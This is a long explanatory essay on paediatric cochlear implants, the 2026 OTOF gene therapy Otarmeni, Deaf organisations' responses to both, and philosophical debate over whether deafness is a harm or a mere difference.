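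In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow compares the cochlear implant to the Babel fish, a creature in Douglas Adams's comic novels that lets people understand every language when they put it in an ear. He argues that if a government gave the fish to every child of a minority it had once punished for speaking its own language, each child might benefit, but the minority would still have cause to feel attacked. Sparrow admits that implants work far less well than the fish, that deafness is arguably a bodily dysfunction as well as a mark of culture, and that most deaf children are born to parents outside the Deaf minority. He thinks the comparison fits best when someone pressures Deaf parents to get an implant for a deaf child.

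### The Michigan case

This had already happened in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Lee Larson (spelled Larsen in some newspapers), a deaf single mother, used ASL at home with her two deaf sons. The local signing programme had no room for them, so they went to a school that taught through speech, where they could not communicate with the staff or the other children. In September 2001, after a complaint of neglect, a court took temporary custody of the boys with Larson's consent and placed them in foster care. She had left them with a friend who, according to Ouellette, abused them. The following April their court-appointed lawyer, Joseph Tevlin, asked the judge to order cochlear implants. The boys were three and four when the judge ruled.

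Larson had looked into implants and decided against them. She wanted her sons to be part of Deaf culture and to make their own decision when they were older. Their father agreed. Tevlin argued that the operation could not wait, because implants work best in very young children. If he was right, implants would help her sons much less by the time they were old enough to decide.

Experts on both sides overstated their case. One told the court that without implants the language areas of the boys' brains would not develop fully, although children who sign from birth develop language normally. *Michigan Judge Rules Deaf Boys Needn't Undergo Surgery* (Hall, 2002) reports that Robert Hoffmeister, a deaf studies specialist at Boston University, called the results of implants "a roll of the dice" and said that children born deaf gained very little. Lane testified that such children "do not do well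 with this device".

On 4 October 2002, Judge Kathleen Feeney refused to order the surgery. She had "no doubt" that implants would be in the boys' best interest, according to Mcclellan (2002), in *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants*. But Michigan law left medical decisions to parents except in an emergency, and this was not one. Feeney also noted that Larson would not take part in the aftercare. Implanted children need years of practice with speech, which these boys would not have got at home, so they were likely to benefit less from the operation than children of hearing parents. Hall adds that Feeney said she would decide whether to order implants if Larson lost custody permanently.

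Nancy Bloch, who led the NAD, joined a rally and said that the case was about parents' rights, not implants. Eleven years earlier, the NAD had asked hospitals to turn parents away. The right that protected Larson equally protects the far larger number of hearing parents who want the surgery.

Ouellette wrote in 2011 that no court had overridden a parent's refusal of an implant. The philosopher Julian Savulescu had argued in 2009 that the law should require implants for suitable deaf children, and compared refusing one to giving a child who had lost a limb crutches instead of a prosthesis. But a child can put on an artificial leg without much help from unwilling parents, while learning to use an implant takes far more cooperation from them.

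### What the children achieved

Later evidence contradicted Lane's testimony. Niparko and colleagues (2010), in *Spoken Language Development in Children Following Cochlear Implantation*, followed 188 children at six American centres who had received implants before age five, along with 97 hearing children. Over three years, the implanted children's understanding of speech improved about twice as fast as their scores before surgery would have predicted. Those implanted before 18 months did best. On average, the implanted children still had not caught up with the hearing children.

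The longest recent record comes from a clinic in Omaha, Nebraska. Kao, Wiseman and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Perception Development From Childhood to Adulthood Following Pediatric Cochlear Implantation*, analysed 2,748 test scores from 294 people who got implants as children between 1992 and 2024. In the easiest tests, parents reported whether their child noticed sounds, and in the hardest, users repeated whole unfamiliar sentences. Audiologists tested the users in a quiet room without letting them lip-read. Users generally kept improving as they grew up, and those who got their implant before 18 months improved faster early on.

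Children with implants in both ears were almost four years ahead of those with one implant and no device in the other ear in recognising words without a list to choose from. Children who wore the device for more than twelve hours a day reached this stage about two and a half years before those who wore it for less than six. Privately insured children were also about two and a half years ahead of children on government insurance, and remained ahead as young adults. If some of this gap is due to money, better services could reduce it.

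Kao and colleagues found that the year of surgery made no significant difference once they had accounted for the other factors. Sparrow had expected implants to keep improving until they no longer risked leaving children between cultures. These tests showed no clear progress toward that point over thirty years of better electronics, although tests in a quiet room may miss improvements that help in noise.

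Kao and colleagues also concluded, doubtfully, that hours of daily use explain the whole benefit of early surgery. This part of their analysis used only each person's latest score, and people who had surgery later scored slightly higher, perhaps because they were older when tested. Daily use and hearing probably affect each other, as the researchers acknowledge, since a child who hears well with an implant has more reason to keep it on.

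Results also differ greatly from child to child. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants*, published in December 2025, covers 278 children in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong. In Chicago, the average score of children learning English rose from 75 before surgery to 292 three years later. But the standard deviation was 129, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about one child in six still scored below 163.

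The Melbourne researchers scored children against others of the same age, on a scale where hearing children average 100. The implanted children's average rose from 74 to 85 in two years, then fell to 70 in the third. A child who keeps learning will still drop on this scale if hearing children learn faster. Some of the fall could also reflect which children came back for testing. About 98% of hearing children score above 70.

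Children with implants can lag for years in finer skills with speech sounds. *Temporal Auditory Resolution, Timed Motor Responses to Auditory Cues, and Phonological Processing*, from October 2026, reports how well Swedish children with implants could repeat made-up words, which they couldn't guess from memory. All were at least eight years old, and their average time with an implant was nearly eight years. Most got fewer consonants right than other researchers have reported for hearing five- and six-year-olds.

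### School, and the children who stop

Many children with implants now go to mainstream schools. Löfkvist, Dahlby-Skoog and colleagues (2025), in *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants*, looked for everyone aged 12 to 22 at a Stockholm clinic who had received an implant before the age of two and a half. They found 135 people, excluded 26 who had not followed the standard school curriculum, and invited the other 109, of whom 50 took part. All 50 went to mainstream schools, and only one mainly signed.

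These figures overstate the benefits of implants, because the researchers left out pupils on other curricula and many of the participants had highly educated parents. A more informative figure is that about four in five of the original 135 had followed the standard curriculum. In *Long-Term Hearing, Language, and Educational Outcomes After Cochlear Implantation in Children*, Arai, Tomioka and colleagues (2025) report that all 12 implanted children at a Japanese hospital moved on to regular junior high classes, but the group was small and all the children had the same genetic syndrome. Being in a regular class also doesn't mean that a pupil can follow the lesson or has friends.

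Fewer studies show how many children stop using the device. Among the 211 users in Omaha whose processors had recorded their hours, 32 wore them for less than six hours a day and 122 for more than twelve. Another 83 users had no such records. People who have stopped using the device are probably the least likely to visit the clinic or respond to researchers, so their number could be higher than clinic records suggest.

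Waltzman and colleagues at New York University found little to support early worries that implants would wear out in growing children, and reported real gains in language, according to Newswise (2001). But 67 of the 294 users in Omaha had a history of revision, usually another operation to repair or replace the device. The surgery also carries small risks of meningitis and damage to the facial nerve.

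Researchers know much less about how these children feel as they grow up. Löfkvist and colleagues cite earlier findings that young people with implants have more symptoms of depression than hearing people of the same age. To tell whether the implants contributed, researchers would need to compare them with similar deaf children who have no implant. Ouellette describes people who grew up with implants and speech alone, felt neither deaf nor hearing, and gained confidence only when they learned to sign. Her evidence is mainly personal accounts, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

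### Should children with implants sign?

Many clinics recommend a listening-and-spoken-language programme after surgery. The best-known kind, Auditory Verbal Therapy, spread across Sweden from about 2005, and over half of the young people in the Stockholm study had received it. A therapist coaches parents to draw the child's attention to sounds and to build language into play, meals and other routines. The child wears the device all day and learns to rely on listening, whereas pupils in the old oral schools relied heavily on lip-reading.

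Some professionals also advise parents not to use sign language. Ouellette describes a strong recommendation that families commit entirely to speech. The reason, which the old oralists also gave, is that a child with an easier way to communicate will use it instead of speech. Sparrow, who is not an oralist, also suspected that the easier a family found signing, the less effort it would put into the implant, but he said that this was a question for evidence and that he might be wrong.

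*Early Sign Language Exposure and Cochlear Implantation Benefits* (Geers et al., 2017) provides the best-known evidence for using speech alone with implanted children. It compared 97 implanted children whose families had never signed with them, had signed for a short time, or had signed for at least three years after surgery. By the end of primary school, more than 70% of the children whose families had never signed had spoken language normal for their age, compared with 39% of those whose families had signed for longest. The children whose families had never signed also read better and spoke more clearly.

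Critics replied in the same journal, *Pediatrics*. Naomi Caselli, who studies how deaf children learn ASL, and two colleagues objected that the study had not measured sign language properly. Parents who add a few signs to spoken sentences and parents who use fluent ASL give a child very different things to learn from. Others pointed out that a child's speech could affect how long the parents signed, since parents have little reason to continue once a child talks well and a strong reason to continue if the child is struggling. The families who signed longest would then include more children with poor speech, even if signing had no effect on speech. Oral schools had once made signing look bad in the same way.

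Newer figures from Omaha have the same problem. Kao and colleagues found that the 30 implant users whose main language was ASL made slower progress on speech tests than those who mainly used English. Some of them may have relied on ASL *because* the implant had not worked well. Young and colleagues cite studies in which signing appeared to help implanted children's speech, but these aren't decisive either, because those families had also chosen to sign.

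Nobody can be sure beforehand how well an implant will work. If parents don't sign and the implant works badly, the child may miss the best years for acquiring any first language. That mistake is much worse, and harder to undo, than spending time learning a sign language that the child could have managed without. *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?*, written for paediatricians, concludes that the benefits of signing clearly outweigh the risks for families who are willing and able to learn. The Canadian Association of the Deaf holds that an implant does not reduce a deaf child's need for access to sign language.

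Hearing parents may have jobs, other children and no sign language teacher nearby, which can make it hard to learn to sign. Still, when two Gallaudet researchers surveyed parents of children with implants for *Children with cochlear implants* (Christiansen and Leigh, 2004), they found that parents generally supported signing both before and after implant surgery. Most also wished their child had had the surgery sooner.

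### What parents chose

The FDA counted about 25,500 American children who had received implants by April 2009, and in 2022 the hearing scientist Fan-Gang Zeng marked the millionth implant worldwide. Surgeons are also operating on children at younger ages. Löfkvist and colleagues report that, among Swedish children who were deaf before learning to speak, the share who got their first implant before their first birthday rose from 14.9% in 2000–2011 to 39.3% in 2018–2023.

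Deaf opposition had faded by 2004, according to AudiologyOnline's *Opposition to Pediatric Cochlear Implantation Fading*, a news item on Christiansen and Leigh's research. Sparrow thinks parents settled the dispute in practice, because once many deaf children had implants, Deaf organisations could either welcome them or become irrelevant to them.

Some Deaf parents changed their minds too. The documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) followed a deaf couple who refused an implant for their deaf daughter, Heather. According to Ouellette, they later chose one for her. By then, implants and the evidence about them had improved, and Heather was more likely to know other children who had one, so the later decision does not necessarily mean that the refusal had been a mistake from the start.

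### Which predictions came true

Lane and Bahan's prediction about the size of the Deaf community is the hardest to check because counts of signers are so rough.

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Children born deaf will gain little speech from implants | Lane and Hoffmeister, in court | Wrong for most children, right for some |
| Implanted children will rely on signing at school and in much of their lives | National Association of the Deaf, 1991 | Wrong for most in the Omaha and Stockholm studies |
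| Some children will end up fluent in neither speech nor sign | Sparrow | Probably right, but the number is unknown |
| Most hearing parents will choose the technology for their children | Sparrow | Right where families can get it |
| Perfect implants would reduce the number of Deaf people | Lane and Bahan | Untested, because no implant is close to perfect |
| Implants work best in very young children | Tevlin, in court | Right on average |
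| Without implants, the brain's language areas cannot develop fully | An expert witness in Michigan | Wrong for children who sign from an early age |
| Implants will restore hearing to deaf children | Most hearing people, by Levy's account | Wrong, since the sound is crude and users are still deaf without the device |

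## Does the objection survive a treatment that can restore hearing?

Opponents of cochlear implants for children argued that implants worked poorly and that deaf children did not need to become hearing. When implants gave only a crude sense of sound, it was hard to tell which reason mattered more. A treatment that works well makes it possible to test this, because people who objected mainly to the poor results should welcome it, while people who objected because they value being Deaf should keep objecting, perhaps more strongly.

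On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved Otarmeni, a gene therapy that has given normal hearing to some children born deaf. It treats one rare form of deafness, but Deaf organisations have already responded to it.

### A working gene for the inner ear

The hair cells need a protein called otoferlin to release the chemical that passes their signal to the auditory nerve. A child who inherits a faulty copy of the OTOF gene from each parent makes no working otoferlin. The hair cells still respond to sound, but the signal never reaches the nerve, and the child is usually profoundly deaf from birth. In *Sound effects*, Schott, Morgan and Schambach (2026) note that the rest of the inner ear stays intact, apparently even into adulthood. This makes OTOF deafness easier to treat than most other kinds.

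A surgeon infuses fluid into the cochlea by much the same route as for an implant. The fluid contains harmless viruses that carry a working copy of the otoferlin gene into the hair cells. The gene is too long to fit in one virus, so Regeneron, which makes Otarmeni, split it between two. A hair cell has to take up both viruses and join the two halves of the gene before it can make otoferlin.

According to Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future*, the therapy does not change a person's own DNA and is not inherited. A treated child will therefore still pass a faulty copy of OTOF to each of their children.

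### What the trials found

Regeneron's *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026) gives results for the first 20 children in the company's trial, all profoundly deaf and between 10 months and 16 years old. Ten received the therapy in one ear and ten in both.

After 24 weeks, 16 of the 20 children (80%) had met the trial's target of a hearing threshold of 70 dB or lower, and one more met it by week 48. Children who hear that well do not usually need an implant. But a threshold of 70 dB is still a disabling loss by the WHO's definition, so a child could meet the target without becoming hearing. Of the 12 children Regeneron had followed for 48 weeks, five (42%) had reached normal hearing, good enough to detect a whisper.

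Babies can't report what they hear, so testers watch for reactions such as a turn of the head. As a check, the researchers recorded electrical responses to sound in the brainstem. None of the children showed these responses before treatment, even to the loudest test sounds, but 14 of the 20 did after 24 weeks.

The trial had no untreated group, but this matters less than usual because children with this condition don't start hearing on their own. The short follow-up is a bigger limitation. The FDA approved Otarmeni 61 days after the application, under an accelerated procedure. Continued approval may depend on evidence that the hearing lasts and that it improves children's speech and quality of life.

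A Chinese trial of a similar therapy followed people for longer, and *Nature* published the results on 22 April 2026, the day before the American approval. Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years* describes 42 participants at eight sites, aged from under one to 32. About 90% heard better in the treated ear. Two of the three adults improved, though less than the children did. Harvard Gazette's *Hearing breakthrough holds up* (2026) reports that half of the participants had normal hearing by the end of the study, which ran for up to two and a half years. The researchers were relieved that the effect lasted in people, because it had faded in early experiments on mice.

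Good hearing does not guarantee good speech. Mass General's *From Implants to Editing* reports that, after gene therapy, children with OTOF deafness did about as well in speech as with implants but were better at hearing in noise, locating sounds and perceiving music. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children*, warn that researchers still know little about the therapy's long-term effect on language, while the benefits of early implants are well established.

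### How few children qualify

About 50 babies a year are born with OTOF deafness in the United States, which is less than 1% of the number of deaf and hard of hearing babies whom American screening programmes identify. Not all 50 will get the therapy in time. Some hospitals screen newborns by listening for faint sounds that healthy outer hair cells produce, and babies with OTOF deafness often pass this test because their outer hair cells work. *Restoration, Not Bypass* (Selvasingh and Shinn, 2026) also reports that fewer than 30% of deaf children get genetic testing.

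A treatment for deafness caused by mutations in the GJB2 gene would reach far more children, because these mutations are the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. The first child was treated in a GJB2 trial in August 2026, according to Gallaudet University. The French company Sensorion had given up its own OTOF therapy that June (Jensen, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*, 2026). In September it got permission for a GJB2 trial in France and hoped to treat the first patients in early 2027 (The Hearing Review, *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial*, 2026). GJB2 therapy has worked in mice, but GJB2 mutations can cause cells in the inner ear to degenerate, so treatment may come too late to help.

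### How Deaf organisations responded

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) published its principles on gene therapy on 7 May 2026, two weeks after the approval. The NAD accepts gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status". Its reasons are that being Deaf is a form of human diversity and that the difficulties Deaf people face come from barriers in society. It did not dispute the trial results or ask for better ones.

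In 2000 the NAD accepted parents' right to choose an implant. In 2026 it opposed a treatment that can give children better hearing than an implant does, which is hard to explain if poor results had been its main concern. So the NAD's objection, at least, has survived a more effective treatment, though it may not last. The NAD took nine years to accept implants as a choice for parents, and it wrote its principles before many American families had used the therapy. It also called informed choice essential and, unlike in 1991, did not ask the FDA to withdraw approval.

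Other organisations were less opposed. The British Deaf Association responded in May 2024 to reports that a toddler named Opal Sandy could hear after treatment in a trial. It said that Deaf people "are not sick or broken" and complained that nobody had consulted them. It wanted a full discussion, with Deaf people at the centre, before regulators approved gene therapy for widespread use.

The National Deaf Children's Society, a British charity for deaf children and their families, promises in *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024) to help families get such treatments where they are clinically appropriate. It also insists that no family should feel bad for choosing or declining them. But it opposes screening the whole adult population for genetic conditions, because it fears that society would stop tolerating deafness.

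The day after the American approval, a group of academics and administrators at Gallaudet University wrote that knowing this moment was coming "does not make it easier". They described welcome, grief and resistance as equally legitimate responses. The university's president announced a formal position on 10 November, according to Gallaudet University's *President Cordano Shares Gallaudet's Position on Gene Editing, Gene Therapy* (2026). Gallaudet does not oppose the therapy and respects families' right to choose it, but wants Deaf people to lead the decisions about their future.

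Families who sought treatment were delighted. Smithsonian magazine's *The FDA Approves the First-Ever Gene Therapy for Deafness* recounts a story Sierra Smith told NPR about her son Travis, who took part in Regeneron's trial. About three months after his treatment, he was asleep in the back of the car when her loud laugh woke him for the first time. CBS News' *Toddler born deaf can hear after gene therapy trial breakthrough* reports that Opal Sandy's parents called the change "absolutely mind-blowing". Parents who enrol a child in a trial already want the child to hear, so their joy is little evidence of how Deaf parents would feel.

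### What deaf people think

An organisation's statement shows what its leaders agreed on, not how many deaf people share the view, and some clearly don't. In The Limping Chicken's *I'm not against gene therapy for deafness* (2024), a writer who suddenly lost their hearing at 47 describes grieving for it for eight years. The writer tried to get to know deaf people but was mostly shunned or ignored, and asked the site to publish the piece anonymously because the subject was so sensitive. Someone deafened in middle age wants back something they used to have, but a person born deaf may not feel that loss.

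Surveys on related questions don't fill the gap. In *Attitudes of Deaf Adults toward Genetic Testing for Hereditary Deafness*, Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (1998) analysed the 1997 conference questionnaires, which were about testing and came long before there was a therapy. *Attitudes of potential participants towards potential gene therapy* covers willingness to join a trial among carriers of a gene for progressive hearing loss, most of whom probably grew up hearing. The surveys Lane cited, in which most Deaf adults refused an implant, were about a much cruder device and about treating the adults themselves.

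Gallaudet has announced a nationwide survey on gene therapy but has not given a date. The survey would be most useful with separate questions about treatment for respondents themselves, for their own children and for the children of hearing parents, because a Deaf adult could easily reject treatment personally but accept it for hearing parents' children.

### Objections that weaken as the therapy improves

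Some early objections did depend on how well the treatment worked. In April 2024 Gallaudet held a panel called "Are we an endangered species?". Gallaudet University's *Faculty experts in biology, philosophy, and history consider what gene editing means* quotes Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a philosopher there, as saying "This is not a cure", because treated children became more like hard of hearing children and still needed language and support. Derek Braun, a geneticist, pointed out that none of the treated children had regained full hearing, though two years later many had.

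The British Deaf Association also argued that a device or therapy can't replace learning a language, and that deaf babies lose precious time before a treatment starts to work. The youngest child in Regeneron's analysis was ten months old, and three of the 20 had not reached the trial's target by the latest count. As with implants, this gives parents a reason to sign with the baby in the meantime, but not to refuse the treatment.

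The NAD's argument that funders should pay for language access, education and inclusion rather than gene therapy also depends partly on how well the therapy works. The British Deaf Association has a more specific complaint, that families in Britain get no government funding to learn to sign. But a child who gains normal hearing may never need an interpreter, so the better the therapy works, the easier the spending is to justify. Regeneron also supplies the drug free in the United States, though families or their insurers may have to pay for the surgery, and the company is very unlikely to have spent its research budget on sign language lessons otherwise. The NAD's argument could become stronger if the free supply ends, since Selvasingh and Shinn note that gene therapies have usually cost far more than ordinary surgery.

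### Consent

Burke has another objection, which becomes stronger as the therapy improves. In a *Gene Therapy* article written before the human trials, Burke argues that children with implants are still deaf and can join the Deaf community when they grow up. A child whose gene therapy succeeds loses that choice permanently, almost certainly without having had a say.

A child whose hearing is restored could still learn to sign, though Deaf people tend to see even fluent hearing signers as different. Burke also argues that gene therapy changes a child's genetic identity. This argument is less convincing, because the therapy adds a gene to cells in the ear without changing the child's own DNA.

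Parents could instead wait until the child can decide. Waiting is more feasible with OTOF deafness than with most kinds, because older children have also benefited from the therapy. The National Deaf Children's Society notes that people under 16 in Britain can consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. But someone who first hears at 15 has missed the years when children pick up spoken language easily. According to Live Science's *'A landmark moment for the field'*, choosing an implant in the meantime rules out the therapy in that ear, because the operation damages the inner ear. Parents could leave the other ear without an implant so that it could be treated later.

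Burke compares gene therapy to surgery on children born with ambiguous genitalia. Doctors can often postpone that surgery without the child losing much, which is a large part of the case for waiting. But a deaf child loses a good deal if hearing is postponed, especially in a family that speaks. Whatever the parents of a deaf baby decide, they rule out something before the child is old enough to choose.

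### Biased information

How well the therapy works does not affect whether parents hear a fair account of deaf life. The NAD argues that doctors shape parents' choices by describing deafness in purely medical terms. The British Deaf Association reports hearing from parents that professionals rarely mention sign language after a diagnosis.

Almost everyone agrees that the remedy is balanced information. The National Deaf Children's Society asks for it, and so does the head of Hands & Voices, an organisation for families, in Regeneron's own announcement. Better information would make parents' choices more trustworthy, but it might not change many of them, since a hearing couple could spend a month with happy Deaf families and still want their baby to hear them.

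### Eugenics and disrespect

The NAD wrote that attempts to eliminate Deaf traits carry "a chilling resonance with historical eugenics". Nazi Germany sterilised thousands of Deaf people, and in the early twentieth century about 30 American states passed sterilisation laws. The historian Brian Greenwald told the 2024 panel that the American laws never named deaf people, and that in the 1920s even the NAD encouraged deaf people not to marry.

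Unlike those policies, gene therapy treats a child who already exists, at the parents' request, and does not stop anyone from having deaf children. Gallaudet, which also cites this history, says it does not equate today's researchers with those of the past. The comparison would fit better if governments or insurers began to penalise parents who refused the therapy. Better results would not remove this worry, because a highly effective therapy would make such pressure more likely.

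Another complaint is that the therapy insults Deaf people. The historian Jaipreet Virdi told NPR that developing it amounts to saying "deafness is a problem, and we must fix that". According to Burke, the researchers reply that one can support treating deafness without supporting discrimination against Deaf people.

This reply works as a defence of parents. A mother can want her son to hear a car behind him, or to share the language she already speaks, without thinking less of anyone who can't. Supporters of the cultural view rely on the same distinction when they defend Deaf parents who hope for a deaf baby, since those parents are not insulting hearing people. The complaint has more force against institutions. If a government pays to make deaf children hear but not to teach their families to sign, Deaf people can reasonably conclude that it values them less.

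### The shrinking community

Burke also sets out the argument critics most often summarise as "cultural genocide". If doctors cure hereditary deafness, there will be fewer deaf children. The number of signers will fall below the critical mass a community needs, and the community will die out.

OTOF therapy alone could not make the signing community too small to survive, because it would apply to only 50 births a year. GJB2 therapy might come closer, but many people are deaf for non-genetic reasons, and well over a hundred other genes can cause deafness. Nobody knows how many signers a community needs. Gallaudet acknowledges that no one has studied how losing these genetic variations would affect Deaf languages and cultures.

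Researchers reply that hearing people can sign too, so sign languages could survive a cure for deafness. But signing died out on Martha's Vineyard once fewer deaf children were born, which suggests that hearing people would not keep sign languages alive on their own.

The threat to the community could therefore become real, and it would grow as the therapy improved. But a better therapy would also benefit each child more, so parents would have more reason to choose it. Levy's objection to preserving Deaf culture by withholding implants applies even more strongly to this therapy, because children who didn't receive it would miss more than the crude sense of sound that an implant provides.

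Refusing the therapy would not save the Deaf community unless many families did so. Even hearing parents who admired Deaf culture could expect their refusal to have a large effect on their child but almost none on the culture's survival. Only a general ban could maintain the community's size, and the NAD has not asked for one.

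## Is deafness a harm or only a difference?

Hearing parents who choose gene therapy for a deaf baby assume that the child's life will go better with hearing. The National Association of the Deaf disagrees and calls being Deaf a form of human diversity. Philosophers have a similar dispute about disability in general. Much of it concerns the work of Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher with limited mobility, who argues that disabilities make people different without making them worse off.

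### Mere difference and bad difference

On the mere-difference view, a disability does not in itself make a person worse off, even if society often does. On the bad-difference view, a disability would tend to make a person worse off even in a society without prejudice or barriers. The two sides therefore disagree about how deaf people would fare in such a society, so evidence that deaf people have trouble finding work today doesn't settle the matter.

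Someone who holds the mere-difference view can accept that disabilities have drawbacks. Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, writes that she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting however well society treated her. She complains that critics attack a much more extreme claim. John Harris, for example, took his opponents to think that disabled people "are not harmed in any way". A supporter can likewise admit that a deaf person will miss a shout from behind, and deny only that such drawbacks make life worse overall.

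The answer also depends on whether the claim is about every deaf person or most of them. Barnes's usual wording, quoted in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*, is that a disability doesn't "by itself or automatically" make someone worse off. A single flourishing deaf person could show that deafness doesn't do this automatically. But *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best version of the opposing view is that a person will probably be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without it. A few flourishing deaf people can't refute that.

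Barnes (2009) had already discussed the point about likelihood in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*. She replies that a group's average wellbeing shows what happened to other people, not what will happen to a particular person. That is little help to parents or doctors, who must decide before they know how a child's life will go and have few guides other than averages. Her better reply is that stigma might explain a low average. If gay people turned out to be less happy than straight people, most of us would blame society before homosexuality.

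### Harder but not worse

Barnes distinguishes *local* quality of life, which concerns one part of a life at one time, from *overall* quality of life, which concerns the whole life. Someone who gets up at six to exercise is worse off locally, because they are sleepy and would like to stay in bed, but may be better off overall. People often reason that a disability makes life harder, so it lowers the person's quality of life, so the person is worse off. Barnes thinks the middle step confuses the two kinds of quality of life.

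Barnes's main comparison is with being gay. Two men cannot have a biological child together, and many gay people face hostility. Some would rather be straight, but many others say being gay has improved their lives on the whole, and few people would now tell them they must be mistaken. Barnes finds the same pattern among disabled people. For example, the writer Rebecca Atkinson, who was slowly going blind, felt inclined to refuse a cure because her other senses had grown stronger as her sight failed.

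This argument shows that a local harm need not be an overall harm, but not that the gains from any particular disability match the losses. Forsdyke (2025), in *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability*, argues that the gains fall short for some painful conditions. Deafness is an easier case for Barnes because it isn't usually painful, and she gives it as a prime example of a disability that seems to involve little suffering.

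The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 2005 that disabilities are not individually neutral, because a person who had all of them would clearly be worse off. In his view, a single disability seems neutral only when the person's other abilities make up for it. Barnes answered that harmless features can be harmful together. For example, a woman with small feet, a small waist, large breasts and great height in the wrong proportions would fall over, though each feature is harmless by itself.

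Her example shows that McMahan's conclusion doesn't follow for every feature, but his explanation fits deafness quite well. Signers need sight for conversation, so going blind threatens their access to language in a way it doesn't for hearing people. This suggests that sight had been making up for the lack of hearing. Barnes counts deafness as a local harm, so she could agree and still say that a deaf person who can see may have lost nothing overall.

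### What makes a life go well?

Judging whether deaf people are worse off overall requires some idea of what makes a life good. Philosophers have three main theories, and these have different implications for deafness.

If a good life is a pleasant one, deafness has an obvious disadvantage, because deaf people never enjoy birdsong or a symphony. *Can It Be a Good Thing to Be Deaf?* (2007), a paper by a hearing philosopher, argues that this disadvantage may be smaller than it seems. Deaf people may get more pleasure from sights and vibrations. The pleasure of hearing also depends on a person's surroundings, and someone who lives between a railway and a school, with neighbours who play loud music, might be happier without it. That is true, but hearing people can wear earplugs at home and take them out when they want to listen to something.

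Another theory is that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. On this theory, the same level of hearing can be bad for one person and neutral for another. The anonymous writer who went deaf at 47 had lost something they wanted back. A woman born deaf who wants Deaf friends, interesting work and a signing family may have everything she wants. But people can want the wrong things because they are ignorant or deceive themselves, so some philosophers count only what a person would want if they were calm and well informed. If being well informed includes knowing what it is like to hear, it is hard to say what someone born deaf would want.

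On the remaining theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. A typical list might include friendship, knowledge and achievement, all of which deaf people can have. If hearing is also on the list, every deaf person lacks one of the goods. Barnes says this wouldn't prove that they are worse off, because a feature that deprives someone of one good may bring another. The answer also depends heavily on who writes the list, since a hearing person might include music and a signer might include the quick intimacy that Carol Padden described between Deaf strangers.

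The Oxford philosophers Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane, Barnes's main critics, try to avoid choosing a theory. In *Disability* (2011), they call a feature of someone's body or mind a disability if it is likely to make that person's life go worse in given circumstances. By this definition, deafness could be a disability in London but not on an island where everybody signs. They deny that all the harm comes from prejudice or injustice.

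Some of the harm deaf people experience depends on both them and the people they deal with. *Can It Be a Good Thing to Be Deaf?* calls such problems relational. For example, a deaf signer and a shopkeeper may struggle to communicate because one can't hear and the other can't sign. The shopkeeper may never have met a signer, so nobody need have behaved badly, and a change in either person would remove the difficulty. When we say that the problem is "in" the deaf person or "in" society, we are usually saying who ought to change.

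The paper argues that whether deafness is a harm or only a difference depends on the situation. Where many people are deaf, it is reasonable to expect everyone else to sign. If only one signer remained in the world and a safe, painless operation could give that person hearing, it would be much less clear that everyone else should learn to sign.

The same paper counts the small size of the signing community as a disadvantage even for people who like it. For example, few hearing people want to discuss the great crested newt, and even fewer signers do. Similarly, someone who loves village life is still slightly worse off if they could never leave the village, because people's tastes change and they enjoy thinking about what they might do. After weighing the advantages and disadvantages, the paper concludes that being deaf may be good for some deaf people and not for others. That conclusion fits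 the deaf people in the earlier sections better than calling deafness simply a harm or simply a difference.

### Would it be wrong to deafen a baby?

Critics of the mere-difference view object that if being deaf is no worse than being hearing, it should be permissible to make someone deaf, and almost everyone is sure that it isn't.

Barnes gives a good explanation of why deafening an adult would be wrong even if people born deaf lived just as well as anyone else. The transition is hard, since someone who goes deaf at forty can no longer chat on the phone, may lose a job, and has to learn a new language. Barnes also thinks we should not interfere in another person's life without justification, even when the interference leaves them no worse off. Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, describe her example of a worker who blinds a colleague while playing carelessly with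 a laser. We can see that the worker acted wrongly without believing that blind people have worse lives.

Barnes devised a case about disabling a baby, who has no job to lose and makes no phone calls. A mother named Cara has a six-month-old daughter, Daisy. Cara values disability as part of human diversity and has good reason to think that any child of hers will be happy. She puts Daisy through a painless procedure that leaves Daisy disabled for life and that Daisy will never remember.

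Suppose a Deaf couple who sign fluently and live among hundreds of other signers have a hearing baby. Nobody in their society is prejudiced against deaf people. A surgeon offers to deafen the baby painlessly. On the mere-difference view, the child can expect as good a life either way, and deafness would let the child share fully in the parents' world. A newborn also wouldn't have to go through a difficult adjustment to losing hearing. The obvious remaining objection to the operation is Barnes's principle that parents should not drastically alter a child's physical development without good reason.

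Kahane and Savulescu replied that cases like this one seem wrong only because disability makes lives go worse. They also said that a principle of non-interference gives the wrong result when the damage has a natural cause. If a natural process were about to disable a fetus and a doctor could stop it, the principle would, if anything, imply that the doctor should not intervene. They added the example of a pregnant woman who takes thalidomide for morning sickness, knowing that it will deform her child's limbs, or takes a drug that will make the child deaf and blind.

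Barnes answered that she too thinks it would be wrong to take these drugs. She called thalidomide a poor example, because an estimated 40% of the babies born with its effects died within a year. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't apply to the other drug, which need not kill anyone. She said her view leaves open the question about natural processes, which depends on whether letting something happen is as bad as doing it. She also saw no reason to expect one explanation for every case, because the cases differ in consent, stigma and the relationship between the people involved.

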